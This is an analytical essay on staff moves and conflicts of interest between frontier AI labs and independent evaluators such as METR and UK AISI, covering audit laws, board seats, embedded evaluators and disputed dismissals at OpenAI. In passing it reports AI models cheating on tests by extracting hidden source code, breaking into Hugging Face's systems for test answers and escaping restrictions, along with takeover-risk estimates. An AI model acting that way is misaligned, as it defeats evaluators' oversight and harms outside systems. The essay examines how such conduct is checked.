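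Leaving before shares vest can also cost an employee money. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Most people with his worries would be tempted to wait. An employee who stays until the shares vest can keep them after leaving, but then has a stake in a company that an evaluator may ask them to assess. Barnes had a stake of this kind and spent a long time trying to get rid of it.

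The labs also take safety staff from each other. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, responsible for preparing the company for the risks of its more powerful models. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the post had attracted attention for its unusually high pay. Painter jokes that METR is humanity's preparedness team, but METR can't offer recruits OpenAI shares.

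Pay still doesn't explain every move. Cunningham, Benton and Engels all accepted METR's terms, and none of the published accounts suggests that pay influenced them. The researcher who left METR for OpenAI also gave the work as the only reason.

### Too few people for the work

Barnes would like METR to be many times its current size of about 35 people, but she can't find enough people to hire. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, told Business Insider that the shortage already limits how many questions the team can study, especially questions about how AI systems reason internally. He said he would be happy to see the whole field grow tenfold.

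Part of the shortage comes from METR's own standards. Candidates may face a coding test, take-home work, technical and behavioral interviews, and a paid trial of about two days in the office. The research job advertised in March 2026 was still listed in June, although employers often leave such listings up permanently. METR could presumably hire faster if it accepted weaker candidates, but that would be a mistake because its reports matter only if people trust them.

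METR's workload has also become harder to plan. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated repeatedly on difficult tasks, sometimes by extracting hidden source code to find the answers. METR gave OpenAI its findings before the model's launch. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to help investigate.

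An evaluator can schedule a pre-release test weeks ahead, but an investigation like this one starts without warning and takes experienced people away from other work. METR also gets requests for help from governments, companies and religious groups. The six employees it placed inside Anthropic in October equaled about a sixth of its summer staff.

Painter is more hopeful than Barnes. He thinks clear regulation would persuade more lab employees to join METR despite the loss of stock, and that the field could then grow very quickly. This is plausible for people like Benton, who want outside checks to have consequences. But regulation would also create many new jobs for the same people, and only some would be at METR.

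### What audit laws would require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to pass a law requiring audits of frontier AI companies. California's attempt, SB 1047, had failed in 2024, and New York's legislators had dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act before the governor signed it. The Illinois audits check whether companies keep their own promises, which Irwin considers a fairly light requirement. Bramwell (2026), in *Column*, objects that even this law depends on a profession that does not exist.

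Massachusetts may go much further. A section of its Mass Wins Act, still before the legislature in November 2026, would require an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. The auditors would get access to models in advance and could question the companies.

That schedule would require about twelve assessments a year across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If each company needed a permanent team as large as the one METR has placed inside Anthropic, the three teams would take up eighteen people, two-thirds of METR's technical staff. A compliance audit might need a smaller team, but a serious evaluation of catastrophic risk could easily need a larger one.

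Congress is considering similar rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have outsiders judge both whether the largest developers follow their safety practices and whether those practices are good enough. Irwin thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in the current Congress. Not all the labs oppose the idea, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party audits in September.

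Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the skills auditors would need, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions or the related questions about company governance. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit designing standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing very intensive but not insurmountable.

Many supporters see financial auditing as the model because private firms do the work under public supervision. But accounting firms can hire graduates every year and train them in existing rules, while AI auditors today mostly learn the job at a lab or an evaluator. Supporters also want auditors with no ties to industry or government. Applied strictly, that condition would exclude many people who already know how to do the work, including recent lab employees.

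An audit firm that charges the companies it examines, as Apollo does for its evaluations, could probably pay more than a nonprofit and might hire from METR. The labs would also need people to prepare the evidence auditors ask for. In its first few years, a strict law could leave METR and UK AISI with fewer experienced staff than they have now.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are drafting a bill that would phase in independent auditors and have the government do some of the auditing until there are enough of them. That would give universities and evaluators time to train people, but the government would have to find its own auditors first.

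## People with ties to both sides, 2026

A count of job changes misses some of the closest ties between labs and evaluators, because people can form them without leaving a job. In September 2026, an adviser at CAISI joined the board that controls OpenAI and kept his government post. In October, six METR employees were working inside Anthropic while still employed by METR. A count can also mislead about the moves it includes. Matt Clifford joined Anthropic from a British public agency that doesn't test models, and the three researchers OpenAI hired from UK AISI and Apollo lost their jobs at OpenAI in the autumn.

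### Christiano's seat at OpenAI

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and joined the American institute in 2024. On 9 September 2026 he announced that he was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns a large share of it. The foundation also put him on its Safety and Security Committee and made him a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds the models. The committee oversees safety and security practices across the organization. It also makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch.

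Accounts differ on whether he kept his job at CAISI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* referred to that job in the past tense and described him as a full director on both boards. The OpenAI Foundation described him as a current senior technical adviser at CAISI and only an observer on the company's board. The Foundation's account is more precise, and it made the appointment. It also announced that he would be recused from some of his government work, which would be unnecessary if he had left. He was almost certainly still at CAISI when he joined the board, which makes this a dual role.

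As a CAISI adviser, Christiano will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, whichever company built the model. The first recusal is probably no more than the law requires. Section 208, the statute on officials who are negotiating for a job, also covers officials who sit on an organization's board, and treats that organization's financial interests as their own. The second looks more cautious than the law requires, but it is sensible, because a harsh government report on a model from Anthropic or Google could help OpenAI, and a tester at CAISI may see a rival's model months before the public does.

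Because of this caution, Christiano can no longer do most of the job the Commerce Department hired him for, which was to design and run tests of frontier models. He can presumably still advise on standards and on research that involves no particular model, but CAISI can no longer use one of its most experienced testers for its central task.

The Foundation announced no matching limits on Christiano's work at OpenAI. He could not take part if CAISI tested an OpenAI model before release, but if CAISI sent the company its findings, they might well reach the Safety and Security Committee, where he would help decide what to do about them. His recusal also does not remove the knowledge of other companies' models that he gained in more than two years of government work, although he must still keep it confidential. The Foundation did not say when the recusal or its talks with him began. If the talks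 went on for some time, section 208 would probably have required him to step back from OpenAI matters well before September.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave his reasons for joining without mentioning CAISI. He thought AI systems may soon automate AI research and could accelerate it extremely quickly, and that current training methods may teach agents to seek power and hide their actions. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and called these numbers subjective. He did not believe the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could greatly reduce it if it chose to, for example by slowing development where necessary and sharing evidence about how well its safeguards work.

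He also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behavior and results they can verify for themselves. This is an evaluator's standard, and it is unusual for a new director to recommend it to the public. By that standard, people should not treat his presence on the board as evidence that OpenAI is safe.

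OpenAI was under scrutiny after several incidents in which its agents had escaped their restrictions and got into outside computer systems. Сизов noted that Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the committee, had not commented publicly on the incidents. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, praised Christiano's technical judgment and government experience and predicted that they would strengthen oversight. The Foundation called Christiano an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

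凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reported that the dual role had prompted discussion of a possible conflict of interest and that the US government had not formally responded. The article named no critics and wrongly described Christiano as the head of CAISI, so it is poor evidence of how widespread the concern was. The concern is reasonable, because CAISI depends on the labs' voluntary cooperation, and OpenAI's competitors might hesitate to show their models to an institute where an OpenAI director works, even one who has promised to keep away from the tests.

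Christiano has continued to criticize the labs since taking the board seat. In November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said of the labs' work on better algorithms that "they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If he was estimating the same thing both times, his figure more than doubled in about two months. It is less clear whether he would publicly criticize a particular OpenAI decision, because he would know of it as a director and directors have duties of confidentiality.

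### Matt Clifford and Anthropic

Two days before Christiano's announcement, Matt Clifford announced that he would step down as chair of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science in fields from neurotechnology to climate. Five days earlier, at the beginning of September, he had become Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America. He had intended to do both jobs. A government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026).

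Clifford said he had completed his first full term in August and did not want the new job to distract from the agency's work. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. Stan thinks the facts fit both versions, and perhaps nobody gave Clifford an ultimatum. But if he had planned to leave when his term ended in August, he would hardly have announced in September that he was staying on. He probably left because of the pressure from Parliament. MPs still wanted to see the department's assessments after he resigned.

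In 2023, Clifford was one of Prime Minister Sunak's representatives for the November AI safety summit. He also advised the taskforce that Ian Hogarth was building, which later became UK AISI. Much of Clifford's work was diplomacy, such as preparing the summit with other governments and AI companies, while Hogarth recruited the researchers who did the testing. Clifford later wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which was about making more use of AI.

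This makes Clifford a borderline case. His move from ARIA to Anthropic is not a move from an evaluator to a lab, because ARIA funds research and does not evaluate frontier models. Calling it an indirect move from the taskforce would stretch the definition too far, even apart from the three years and several other public roles in between. Advising the taskforce gave him a tie to an evaluator, but it was not his main job. If it counted as employment, the same would apply to everyone else on the taskforce's advisory board.

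Clifford's tie matters even though the count excludes him. He now deals with governments, including Britain's, on Anthropic's behalf. The British government runs UK AISI, which can test Anthropic's unreleased models only if the company agrees. If Anthropic and the government ever disagree over what the institute may see, Clifford could be negotiating with an institution he helped to create and with officials he used to advise. A junior engineer who left the institute for Anthropic would be counted but would have much less influence over the institute's access.

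Clifford's dual role ended within a week and Christiano's did not, which is odd because Christiano has the more direct conflict on subject matter. CAISI tests OpenAI's models, while ARIA doesn't test any lab's models. This may be partly because the OpenAI Foundation published Christiano's recusal together with his appointment, whereas MPs had to ask what safeguards the British department had accepted. The jobs at the labs also differ. Anthropic hired Clifford, an agency chair, to represent its interests to governments. Christiano, a government adviser, serves on a committee that exists, at least on paper, to restrain OpenAI, which is easier to defend.

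### METR employees inside Anthropic

The six people Anthropic took in from METR in October 2026 are embedded evaluators who remain METR employees. METR had sent people into labs before, but for shorter and narrower work. According to its list of posts, METR published results in March from a staff member who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

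Anthropic announced the new arrangement on 15 October. According to 春夏冬 (2026), a Japanese news article titled *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six people from METR have company hardware, a workspace and internal tools, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can watch how the company trains a model and how its safeguards operate, whereas an ordinary evaluator would test the finished product. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

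Anthropic lists customer data, material covered by lawyer-client privilege, and the architecture (internal design) of its models as examples of information that remains off limits. It said it withholds architecture because evaluators work with several companies and may reveal something by accident. It added that a leak about architecture would be especially likely to matter, while the information seldom helps in judging risk. When it does help, Anthropic's staff can share it with explicit internal approval.

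The contract also separates the six from the rest of METR, including colleagues who are working with Anthropic on other projects. This protects the secrets of Anthropic, its customers and its partners from an organization that also tests OpenAI's and Google's models. It also makes METR's own quality control harder. Researchers normally catch each other's mistakes by looking at the same evidence, but most of METR cannot see this evidence, so the six will have to check each other's work.

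#### What they may publish

Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, the company chooses what they see and must approve what they publish. In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require them to remove information in categories fixed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, but they can say publicly whether they think the removal was justified. METR is in the top tier, with similar publishing rights and much deeper access. Anthropic's other evaluators are at an earlier stage, with less access and weaker publishing rights.

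Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing an unwelcome conclusion about Anthropic's risks, incidents or safety practices, but it makes the final decision on whether a given piece of evidence falls into one of the protected categories. If it used that power to remove the evidence for an embarrassing finding, readers would learn of the removal only from METR, and they would have to trust METR's assessment of how strong the evidence was.

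METR has published at least three assessments of Anthropic since the announcement, but at least two of them don't fairly test these terms. METR staff wrote the first, dated 20 October, under an earlier commission that gave Anthropic the right to block publication or remove any passage. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic did neither, and discussions before publication changed none of the conclusions. Two more followed on 5 November. One reviews the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's August risk report. The other is the assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, from which Anthropic cut most of the key evidence. METR had agreed that Anthropic could cut any nonpublic information from that assessment, which is much broader than a short list of protected categories, so METR probably did the work under separate terms.

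How much Anthropic cuts depends on more than what it is allowed to cut. It had full power to censor the October review and cut nothing, but it cut a great deal from the assessment of its research. The written terms matter most when METR finds something the company badly wants to keep secret, which may not have happened yet.

#### Pay and later jobs

Anthropic is in talks with METR and other nonprofits about trials in which the evaluators pay for embedded work out of their own funds. This fits METR's rule against taking money from labs. By contrast, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly. Anthropic says it would rather have the money come from a government or from a pooled fund with several contributors, but no such fund exists. METR's donors may therefore be paying the salaries of people who work inside one of the world's richest AI companies.

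No published account of the arrangement mentions whether Anthropic may later hire any of the six. METR's published conflict-of-interest summary has nothing specific about jobs. Anthropic's ban on equity for evaluators excludes METR researchers who already own shares, but not those who hope to receive some later. The unpublished contract may contain a stricter rule, but no public rule would prevent an embedded evaluator from leaving METR and joining Anthropic within days.

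Anthropic likens embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. In the United States, such a senior examiner cannot take a paid job with the bank for a year after leaving the regulator. Congress imposed this cooling-off period because an examiner who expects a job offer may go easy on the people who could make it. The same reasoning applies more strongly to METR's team of six than to evaluators who test a model from their own office, because over several months the six will get to know the people who make hiring decisions, and those people will see how well they work.

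METR could not simply copy the rule, because California law would probably void it, and an agreement between two employers not to hire each other's staff can raise problems under competition law. Anthropic could still announce its own policy of not recruiting embedded evaluators for a year after they leave its offices. This would limit its hiring very little, since it can recruit from almost anywhere else, but the six might object to losing access to one of the highest-paying employers in their field.

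METR disclosed that an evaluator on one of its November assessments was discussing a job with Anthropic. Disclosure works tolerably well for a single dated report, but it is less suited to someone who spends months inside a company and may first hear about an opening in casual conversation.

#### Doubts about embedding

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed evaluators and named METR as an example. Gyges attacked the idea soon afterward, in September, before Anthropic had published the terms. Gyges argued that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority, that METR has too few people, and that its staff would not count as independent under the rules for financial auditors. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would normally have to withdraw.

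The October terms address only some of these concerns. The contract is enforceable, which gives METR some protection while it lasts, and the right to publish without approval is a real concession. But Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily, and nothing made public obliges it to renew. The terms also don't address friendships between the two groups, and having them share an office will probably create more.

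In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Apollo Research welcomed the labs' promises but warned that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't influence a lab's decisions. It proposed that embedded teams try to prove or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. This would also help limit bias from personal ties, because an evaluator who must judge a specific claim has less room to favor friends than one who writes a general impression. Apollo has an interest in the question, since it sells evaluations to the labs and may want to supply embedded teams itself.

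EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to pay for them and protect their independence. A rule on hiring these evaluators later would belong in that proposal.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang previously worked at UK AISI, and Mikita Balesni at Apollo. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that at OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni worked on the company's own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR's independent inquiry. Wang was a program manager on OpenAI's safety team. METR published its report on the incident in late August.

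The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed all three. On 8 October, the three published a four-page letter addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which probably included the committee that Christiano had joined the month before. OpenAI responded with a memo to its staff and, on 9 October, a public statement.

#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI has described the cause only in general terms. When the news broke, it said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and so broken the trust its work requires. In its 9 October statement, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on such information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan reported. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. It did not connect the dismissals with METR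 or the Hugging Face incident.

The company has not disclosed which documents were involved, who received them or which policy each person broke, so outsiders cannot check its account. Employers often keep such details private, partly to avoid lawsuits and partly out of fairness to the people they have dismissed.

#### The researchers' accounts

In their letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. The site had published an article on the subject on 1 September. They wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs, and the way the company talked about them, were making colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to make sure its most advanced models could still be monitored, to honor its commitment to place outside evaluators inside the company,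 and to preserve a culture of open disagreement. They also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access.

Each of the three also posted an explanation on social media, and their explanations differ. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said he was told only orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job.

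Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email, a reason unrelated to METR. She wrote that the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. She believes the dismissals signal to remaining employees that they could be next if they raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups.

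Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, but his explanation does not include the reason OpenAI gave him. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it in his work with other companies.

#### Former evaluators as go-betweens

OpenAI and Korbak may be describing the same events. The contact person for an outside investigation must often decide what the investigators need to see and whether he may show it to them. If Korbak had sent METR a document without the required approval because METR plainly needed it, OpenAI could sincerely call that a breach of policy, while he could see it as doing his job. There is no public evidence that this happened.

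OpenAI may have used a minor breach as a pretext, or Korbak may have done something much worse than he has admitted. METR's staff know what he sent them and could settle part of the argument, but they presumably owe OpenAI confidentiality on the disputed material.

No single explanation fits Wang's account well. If OpenAI dismissed the three for cooperating with METR, it is unclear why it included a program manager who is not known to have worked on METR's inquiry. If it dismissed them over leaked information, the email access she describes is a different kind of offense. Perhaps OpenAI investigated them together because they were friends or close colleagues and found separate faults in each. Reports of the case do not settle which explanation is correct.

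The case does show that a leading lab chose a former government evaluator to deal with an outside one. Korbak was a natural choice because he had worked at UK AISI on arguments for the safety of AI systems. He would have known what an investigator needs to see before believing such an argument, and METR's researchers could talk to him without first explaining their methods. If labs routinely use people like him in this way, moves from evaluators to labs may improve outside testing, even though the evaluators lose staff.

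His background probably matters less to the dismissal than it might seem, even if thinking like an evaluator led him to share more than someone who had only worked in labs would have. He had also worked at Anthropic, and a contact person who had spent a whole career in labs could have run into the same trouble, because the position comes with conflicting pressures. The evaluator always wants more information, the company's lawyers and security staff want to release less, and the contact person depends on the company for a salary. One disputed case cannot show whether former evaluators handle these pressures better or worse than others do.

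A clear written rule would help whoever does the job next. It could list what the contact may share freely, name the person who decides on the rest, and require a quick answer. Without one, an employee who has followed the news has good reason to refer every question from METR to a lawyer. An outside investigation can still go ahead, but it takes longer and investigators learn less, since much of what they find out comes from informal conversation with people who know where the problems are.

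On 22 October, after the dismissals, METR released the results of three weeks of testing of OpenAI's internal monitoring by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research. METR did not give dates for the testing, so it may have ended before OpenAI fired anyone. The researchers' fear about access will be easier to judge once it is known whether OpenAI has let in an embedded team and how the terms compare with Anthropic's.

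## Timing, seniority and net direction

According to the public record, fourteen people made fifteen direct moves between frontier labs and the four evaluators from 2021 to December 2026. Nine moves were from a lab to an evaluator and six were from an evaluator to a lab. Tomek Korbak moved once in each direction. Net direction, the number of moves to labs minus the number to evaluators, is 6 − 9 = −3, a small net gain for the evaluators.

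The main direction of moves has changed over time, which the total doesn't show. Every move dated before 2025 was to an evaluator, and most since then have been to a lab.

### The combined count

The table below lists each move under the year the person left their old employer, or the most likely range if nobody has published a date. Moves that were probably direct count as direct. Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes went to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which counts as METR here because METR grew out of ARC. A move still counts if the person was later dismissed.

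| Year | From a lab to an evaluator | From an evaluator to a lab |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Christiano | None |
| 2021 or 2022 | Barnes | None |
| 2023 | Leung | None |
| 2024 | Irving | None |
| 2025 | Cunningham | Kelly |
| 2025 or 2026 | None | Korbak, Wang, Balesni, probably Matthews |
| 2026 | Benton, Engels | None |
| Undated | Saunders, Korbak (from Anthropic) | A METR researcher who joined OpenAI |
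| Total | 9 | 6 |

The next table sorts the same fifteen moves by evaluator, lab and seniority. Seniority means the person's post at the evaluator, which determines how much influence they had over its assessments.

| Group | From a lab to an evaluator | From an evaluator to a lab | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, including ARC | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| UK AISI | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Apollo Research | 0 | 1 | +1 |
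| CAISI, including US AISI | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Founder or head | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Research lead | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Other staff | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Ten of the fifteen moves were to or from OpenAI, partly because the three dismissals were publicized. METR's large surplus is also partly due to its arrivals being easier to trace than its departures.

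Among ordinary staff, five people went each way. The evaluators' net gain comes entirely from leaders. Two founders and two research leads came from labs, while only one leader, Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, went to a lab. A few people are hard to classify. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo but worked there as a research scientist, so he is counted as ordinary staff. Korbak's old forum profile lists him as a senior research scientist at UK AISI. Counting him as a research lead would add one move in each direction to the research lead row and leave its net figure unchanged.

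### Net direction under two rules

The first rule counts only direct moves, while the second also counts indirect moves and board seats. The table starts with the cases that meet the first rule and removes the weakest one at a time, then restores the full list and adds more cases.

| Moves included | To labs | To evaluators | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| All direct moves | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Without the two founders | 6 | 7 | −1 |
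| Also without Korbak's move from Anthropic | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Also without Saunders | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| All direct moves, plus one indirect move (Jacobson) | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Also two board seats (Christiano at OpenAI, Kokotajlo at Apollo) | 7 | 11 | −4 |

Under the first rule, the two founders matter most. Excluding them makes sense if the question is whether evaluators can hire people away from labs, and it reduces the evaluators' surplus to one. The evidence is weakest for Korbak's move from Anthropic and Saunders's move to METR. Excluding those two moves as well makes the net direction slightly toward the labs.

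If Kelly held another main job between the American institute and Anthropic, her move was indirect. The first rule would then count one fewer move to the labs, reducing the evaluators' net loss to four (5 − 9 = −4).

The second rule adds little. Josh Jacobson probably went from Anthropic to METR with other jobs in between, and the two board seats cancel out. Christiano's 2024 appointment to the American institute does not count as a new move, because he had already left OpenAI for ARC.

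Six cases fall just outside even the wider rule. Two would add to the flow toward labs: Matt Clifford, who advised the British taskforce years before he joined Anthropic, and Joe Benton, if his time with that taskforce was a job. Counting both gives a net flow of 9 − 11 = −2. The other four would add to the flow toward evaluators: Christiano's 2024 appointment, Chris Painter's part-time contract at OpenAI, Chris Summerfield's unclear role at DeepMind, and Page Hedley's move to Guidelight, which is not one of the four evaluators. Counting all six gives 9 − 15 = −6. Under the wider rule, the net flow is therefore toward evaluators whichever of these cases are counted, although all of these totals still include the founders.

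Splitting the direct moves by date changes the net figure much more. Subtracting moves to evaluators from moves to labs gives 0 − 4 = −4 for the dated moves through 2024 and 5 − 3 = +2 for those from 2025 on. The three undated moves could fall in either period. If both undated arrivals at evaluators came after 2024 and the METR researcher left before 2025, the later figure is 5 − 5 = 0. With the opposite dates, it is 6 − 3 = +3. Matthews's date is also a guess, and if he moved before 2025, each of these later figures would fall by one. In most combinations, the labs have still gained more people from evaluators than they have lost to them since 2025, whereas no one is known to have left an evaluator for a lab before then.

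Banking regulation offers a precedent for a change in net direction. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used a large sample of public CVs to track American regulators' moves between government and private jobs. Net flows into regulation were higher in downturns than in booms, mainly because more regulators left for the private sector during booms. AI companies have been booming for as long as evaluators have been losing staff to them. If the same forces apply, a slump at the labs would send some of those people back, even if the evaluators' independence had not changed.

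The number of moves also differs from the number of people still in place. Of the nine who went to evaluators, Irving, Korbak and Saunders have since left, Leung has become a part-time vice-chair, and Christiano remains only as an adviser who takes no part in model evaluations. Of the six who went to labs, OpenAI dismissed three. Four people from labs now work full time at evaluators, all at METR, and as far as anyone has reported, three former evaluators work at labs.

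### How easily the result could change

Four unrecorded departures to labs would change the net count from −3 to +1. If the founders are excluded, two would be enough to make it positive. Four people are about 3% of the roughly 135 staff at METR and UK AISI, and a smaller share if Apollo and CAISI are included. It would not be surprising if four UK AISI researchers had moved to Google DeepMind since 2023 and only their colleagues knew.

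Unrecorded moves from labs to evaluators could just as easily reverse the finding for recent years. Three more such moves since 2025 would change the net figure from +2 to −1. Apollo has no recorded hire from a frontier lab apart from its board member, and a few engineers there who had previously worked at DeepMind for a year would be enough to change the result.

Neither total is adjusted for the labs' much larger size. Four of the six people who joined labs came from METR and UK AISI, and those four were roughly 3% of the two organizations' staff. The labs publish no comparable headcount, but if the three together employ 10,000 people, the nine who left them for evaluators were 0.09% of their staff. On those figures, someone at METR or UK AISI was about thirty times as likely to move to a lab as someone at a lab was to move to an evaluator. If the labs employ only 5,000 people, the ratio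 is still about sixteen.

These rates are rough because they divide moves over almost six years by staff numbers from 2026, when all the organizations were larger than before, but the gap between the rates is too wide for this to matter much. The gap doesn't show that lab staff dislike evaluation. Even if every technical job at METR went to someone from a lab, fewer than thirty people would have moved, and the rate among lab employees would still be tiny.

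The nine arrivals also differ in significance from the six departures because of the organizations' headcounts. A lab can replace one safety researcher among many, but METR's three known hires from labs since September 2025 make up about a ninth of its 27 technical staff. If either Benton or Engels went back, the loss would be noticeable.

#### Automated counts of moves between labs

Even counts of much better publicized moves can change with the definition used. In late August and early September 2026, an automated research tool made by the company Keenable produced several reports on researchers who had moved between frontier labs since the start of 2025. Keenable's *Meta absorbed the largest frontier-lab talent flow since 2025* (2026), dated 26 August, listed 20 moves. A week later, Keenable's *57 researchers changed frontier labs since 2025* (2026) listed almost three times as many.

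Much of the difference comes from what counts as a frontier lab. The shorter list covers moves between major labs, while the longer one covers thirteen organizations, including new companies that former lab researchers founded. But two Keenable reports from 28 August also differ. *OpenAI supplied over half of every lab-to-lab researcher move* (2026) has 31 moves and *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) has 50, although both were meant to list named researchers over the same months.

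People who move more than once further complicate the count. Keenable's *Meta raided OpenAI in mid-2025, then Anthropic drained Google DeepMind* (2026) counts 43 moves by 38 researchers, including three by Barret Zoph. Sources can also disagree on dates. One list has Rohan Anil moving from Meta to Anthropic in June 2025, and another says April 2026.

The reports do agree that more researchers went from OpenAI to Meta than along any other route. That lead is so large that the choice of definition hardly affects the direction. The evaluators lead by only three moves, so a different definition could change the direction, and most of the people involved are far less famous than the researchers Meta was recruiting.

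### Leaders first, other staff later

Evaluators plausibly drew their leaders from the labs in the early years and lost ordinary staff to the labs later. The dated moves fit this pattern closely. The first four people to move from a lab to an evaluator became founders or research leads, and the next three joined as technical staff. If these seven had moved in random order, the chance of the four leaders moving first would have been 1 in 35.

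That figure makes the pattern look firmer than it is. Korbak and Saunders joined evaluation organizations as ordinary staff, but the dates are unknown. If both joined before 2025, the chance of finding all four leaders in the early group rises to about 12%.

The result also depends on using the person's rank at the evaluator. Benton led a research team at Anthropic, while Barnes is not known to have led one at OpenAI. If movers are ranked by their posts at the labs, three of the first four were leaders, as was one of the last three. Random order would produce a split at least that lopsided 13 times in 35. So the labs may have been losing senior people all along, and the change may have been in the jobs open to them. In 2021 a researcher from OpenAI could found an evaluator, but by 2026 METR already had a founder, a president and a staff of 35.

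Most early leaders did not come from labs. At the end of 2024, lab alumni held only three of the thirteen top posts at the two government institutes, and Apollo's two known founders came from elsewhere. Even some people in charge of testing were career officials. Nate Burnikell was head of safety in the original taskforce and later led UK AISI's technical research and evaluation teams, according to his biography page on the British government's website. His earlier work included programs to house Ukrainian refugees and respond to COVID.

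Someone who "came from a lab" may also have worked there only briefly. Leung was at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to National Technology News' *UK government appoints former OpenAI executive as new AI adviser*. By the autumn of 2026, she had spent longer at the institute than at OpenAI.

The recorded moves from evaluators to labs did come later, but this may be because the evaluators were small and new, so few people could have left before 2025. The METR researcher who joined OpenAI had stayed at METR about 1.7 years. Someone who joined the British institute in October 2023 and stayed as long would have left in the middle of 2025, around when the known departures began. A wave of departures at that point would be normal at any new organization, even if labs had done nothing to recruit its staff.

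Kelly, who headed an institute, does not fit the second half either. Researchers have also continued to move from labs to evaluators, and the two best-publicized such moves since Irving's came in September 2026.

### From testing a lab to working there

The most useful interval for judging a possible conflict of interest is the time between a person's last evaluation of a lab and their first day of work there. This interval can be estimated from the public record, even roughly, for only two of the six people who joined labs.

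Kelly's institute published its evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, and she left on 5 February 2025. At least two months therefore passed between that publication and her start at Anthropic, but the upper limit is unknown because her start date is not public. She was the director, not a tester, and may have overseen later work on Anthropic's models that the institute kept private, in which case the interval between evaluation and hiring could be shorter.

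Balesni's last public work on OpenAI's models before his move there came out in September 2025, and OpenAI had dismissed him by 1 October 2026. He therefore joined OpenAI at most about a year after that work came out. Apollo kept testing OpenAI's models in the meantime. According to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, Apollo's evaluations appear in OpenAI's safety reports for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, among others. If Balesni worked on one of those evaluations, the true gap would be closer to zero.

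No public evaluation of the new employer's models lists any of the other four by name, so there is no starting date to measure from. Korbak's forum profile lists posts about UK AISI's research program dated 1 August 2025, which suggests that he joined OpenAI after that.

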